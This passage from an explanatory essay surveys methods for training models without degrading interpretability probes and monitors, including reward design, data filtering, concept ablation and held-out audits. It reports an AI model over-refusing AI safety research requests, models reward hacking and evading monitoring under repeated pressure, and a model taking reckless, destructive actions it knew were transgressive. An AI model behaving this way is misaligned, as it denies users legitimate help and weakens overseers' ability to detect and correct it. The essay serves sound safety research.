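Steven Byrnes hopes to get similar protection by changing how the AI learns. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but takes human compassion as evidence that another design is possible. People react when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into reward. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the brain updates its beliefs by predicting what will happen, and uses reward to update its desires, which score plans as good or bad. An AI built this way could have a detector that reads its beliefs and alters its reward. The reward would update only the desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs to become harder to read.

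In a footnote added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes concedes that the proposal could still fail. The system's beliefs might already include two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Reward wouldn't create the second plan, but would reinforce it if the system happened to carry it out. The system could also reach an undetected plan gradually, through plans that set off the detector less and less. Like a frozen copy, the proposal stops reward from directly changing the reading of a given plan, but not from changing which plans the system chooses.

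Language models also lack such a separation between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits an update to chosen weights, but added that weights responsible only for desires may not exist.

The purpose of the reward may also matter. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Kaufmann and colleagues found that rewarding a model's written reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring when the reward conflicted with the one for the final output. Their framework predicts no such damage when the two rewards agree or are unrelated. Nanda similarly guesses that training on a model's internals to improve coding style would damage audits much less than training on them to make the model safe.

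### Filtering and labelling data

Developers can also use a probe's reading to decide which examples to train on, or which of two answers to label as better. The reading then supplies one bit per example or pair, and no gradient passes through the probe.

Suppose the car maker has 1,000 possible training answers, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe removes 90 of the deceptive ones and no honest ones. The assistant then trains on the remaining 910 answers, including the 10 deceptive ones that the probe missed. If the assistant learns to deceive from those 10, an audit with the same probe will probably miss its lies too.

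How developers use the labels also matters. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models learned much less evasion from training on fixed pairs than from reinforcement learning with a reward model based on the same labels. Filtering out visible misbehaviour may not be enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the reward hacks from one model's answers and trained another model on the rest. The second model still learned to reward hack, possibly because the remaining answers passed on the trait in a form nobody could see.

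### Changing activations without scoring them

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As Riché, Tan and colleagues explain in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), this method removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training, both when the network computes its output and when the gradient runs back through it. For one direction *v* of length 1,

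new activations = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v*

In the earlier sparse-feature example, the brake assistant's activations were (3, 4, 0.5) and "hiding a fault" was the direction (0, 0, 1). Ablating that direction during training would change the activations to (3, 4, 0), so the model learns to do the task without it. Developers stop ablating the direction when they deploy the model. The loss doesn't include any reading of the direction, so training doesn't reward the model for producing a clean reading.

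The model may still learn to get around the ablation during training. Nanda, who helped develop the method, says an intervention has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it. If the model can do the task another way, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative.

The method relies on people choosing which directions to remove, and Nanda says it seems to work "somewhat". According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the leading directions of variation without human judgement eliminated misalignment but destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task.

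Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with other methods in nine set-ups, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment. On average, ablation gave a worse trade-off than the best methods, although the uncertainty was large. Those methods instead supplied the unwanted trait during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn it. When researchers supplied the trait through a prompt, it often came back in response to similar prompts, even ones with instructions not to show it, so an ordinary behavioural test could have missed it.

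The comparison was based on the models' answers, so it doesn't show how ablation affects a probe. If a model learned the unwanted concept along other directions, a probe that read only the removed direction would fail to detect it, even though nobody had trained the model on the probe's score.

### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire wants finer control over what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) uses the example of a text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate, which would teach a model both skills at once. To separate them, Goodfire estimates how training on the text would affect each sparse feature:

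effect on a feature = average over tokens of strength × (feature's direction · gradient)

A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model still trains on pirate talk and learns to produce it another way. The company says it has other ways to alter the gradient that training has not circumvented so far, but the essay gives few details. The company also cites its hallucination work, where it says the probe kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

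Critics reply that developers would have to identify and correctly interpret every part of the gradient, because whatever they reject could otherwise return through the parts they don't understand. *BLOCK-EM*'s results support this concern, since misalignment came back through features outside the penalised set. Another critic, commenting on Nanda's post, worried that Goodfire would sell its methods to leading AI companies, which would then lose interpretability as a held-out test. Nanda had talked to Goodfire and didn't think this was its main plan.

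Goodfire accepts a tension between using interpretability for training and using it for testing. It suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping slower, more thorough ones, such as activation oracles, for the final test. But it acknowledges that tools that share assumptions about how models represent information can't be fully independent, and that any solution of this kind would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

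### Readings that only prompt an investigation

If a reading only leads people to investigate, it affects the weights only through the changes they decide to make. Anthropic describes such a process in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. It says it doesn't train against monitoring of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. It does act on what its monitoring and audits find, but it doesn't use them to develop fixes. Instead, developers build a simple test that reproduces the problem and compare possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix is separate from both the test and the monitoring and audits.

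For subtler problems, Anthropic says it waits to attempt a fix until it understands the cause. When a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company traced the refusals to an imbalance in other training data, which had made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. It has not tried to fix some issues, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough.

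These precautions limit how much the weights can adapt to the audit, but the effects of repeated rounds still accumulate. Anthropic doesn't train against its monitoring of reinforcement learning, and it found that this monitoring withstood single attempts to get around it but not repeated attempts with feedback.

Developers can also accidentally break a policy of keeping a signal out of training. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to accidentally put training pressure on a signal that developers meant to hold out. This error exposed written reasoning, not activations, but a similar mistake could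 expose a probe.

The damage from a signal that has become unreliable depends on how much developers rely on it. In early 2026, Nanda considered the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards experimental and "non-load-bearing", and Anthropic called its interpretability investigations exploratory in its February risk report.

In the assessment of Mythos Preview, researchers used interpretability to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. When they suppressed its internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic counted this as some evidence that the model wasn't hiding misalignment during tests, but relied mainly on monitoring real use inside the company. It said it had no direct evidence that the suppression method would reliably detect such hiding. Anthropic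 decided not to release the model generally because of the large increase in its capabilities, according to the system card.

In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability to help explain behaviour already visible without it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.
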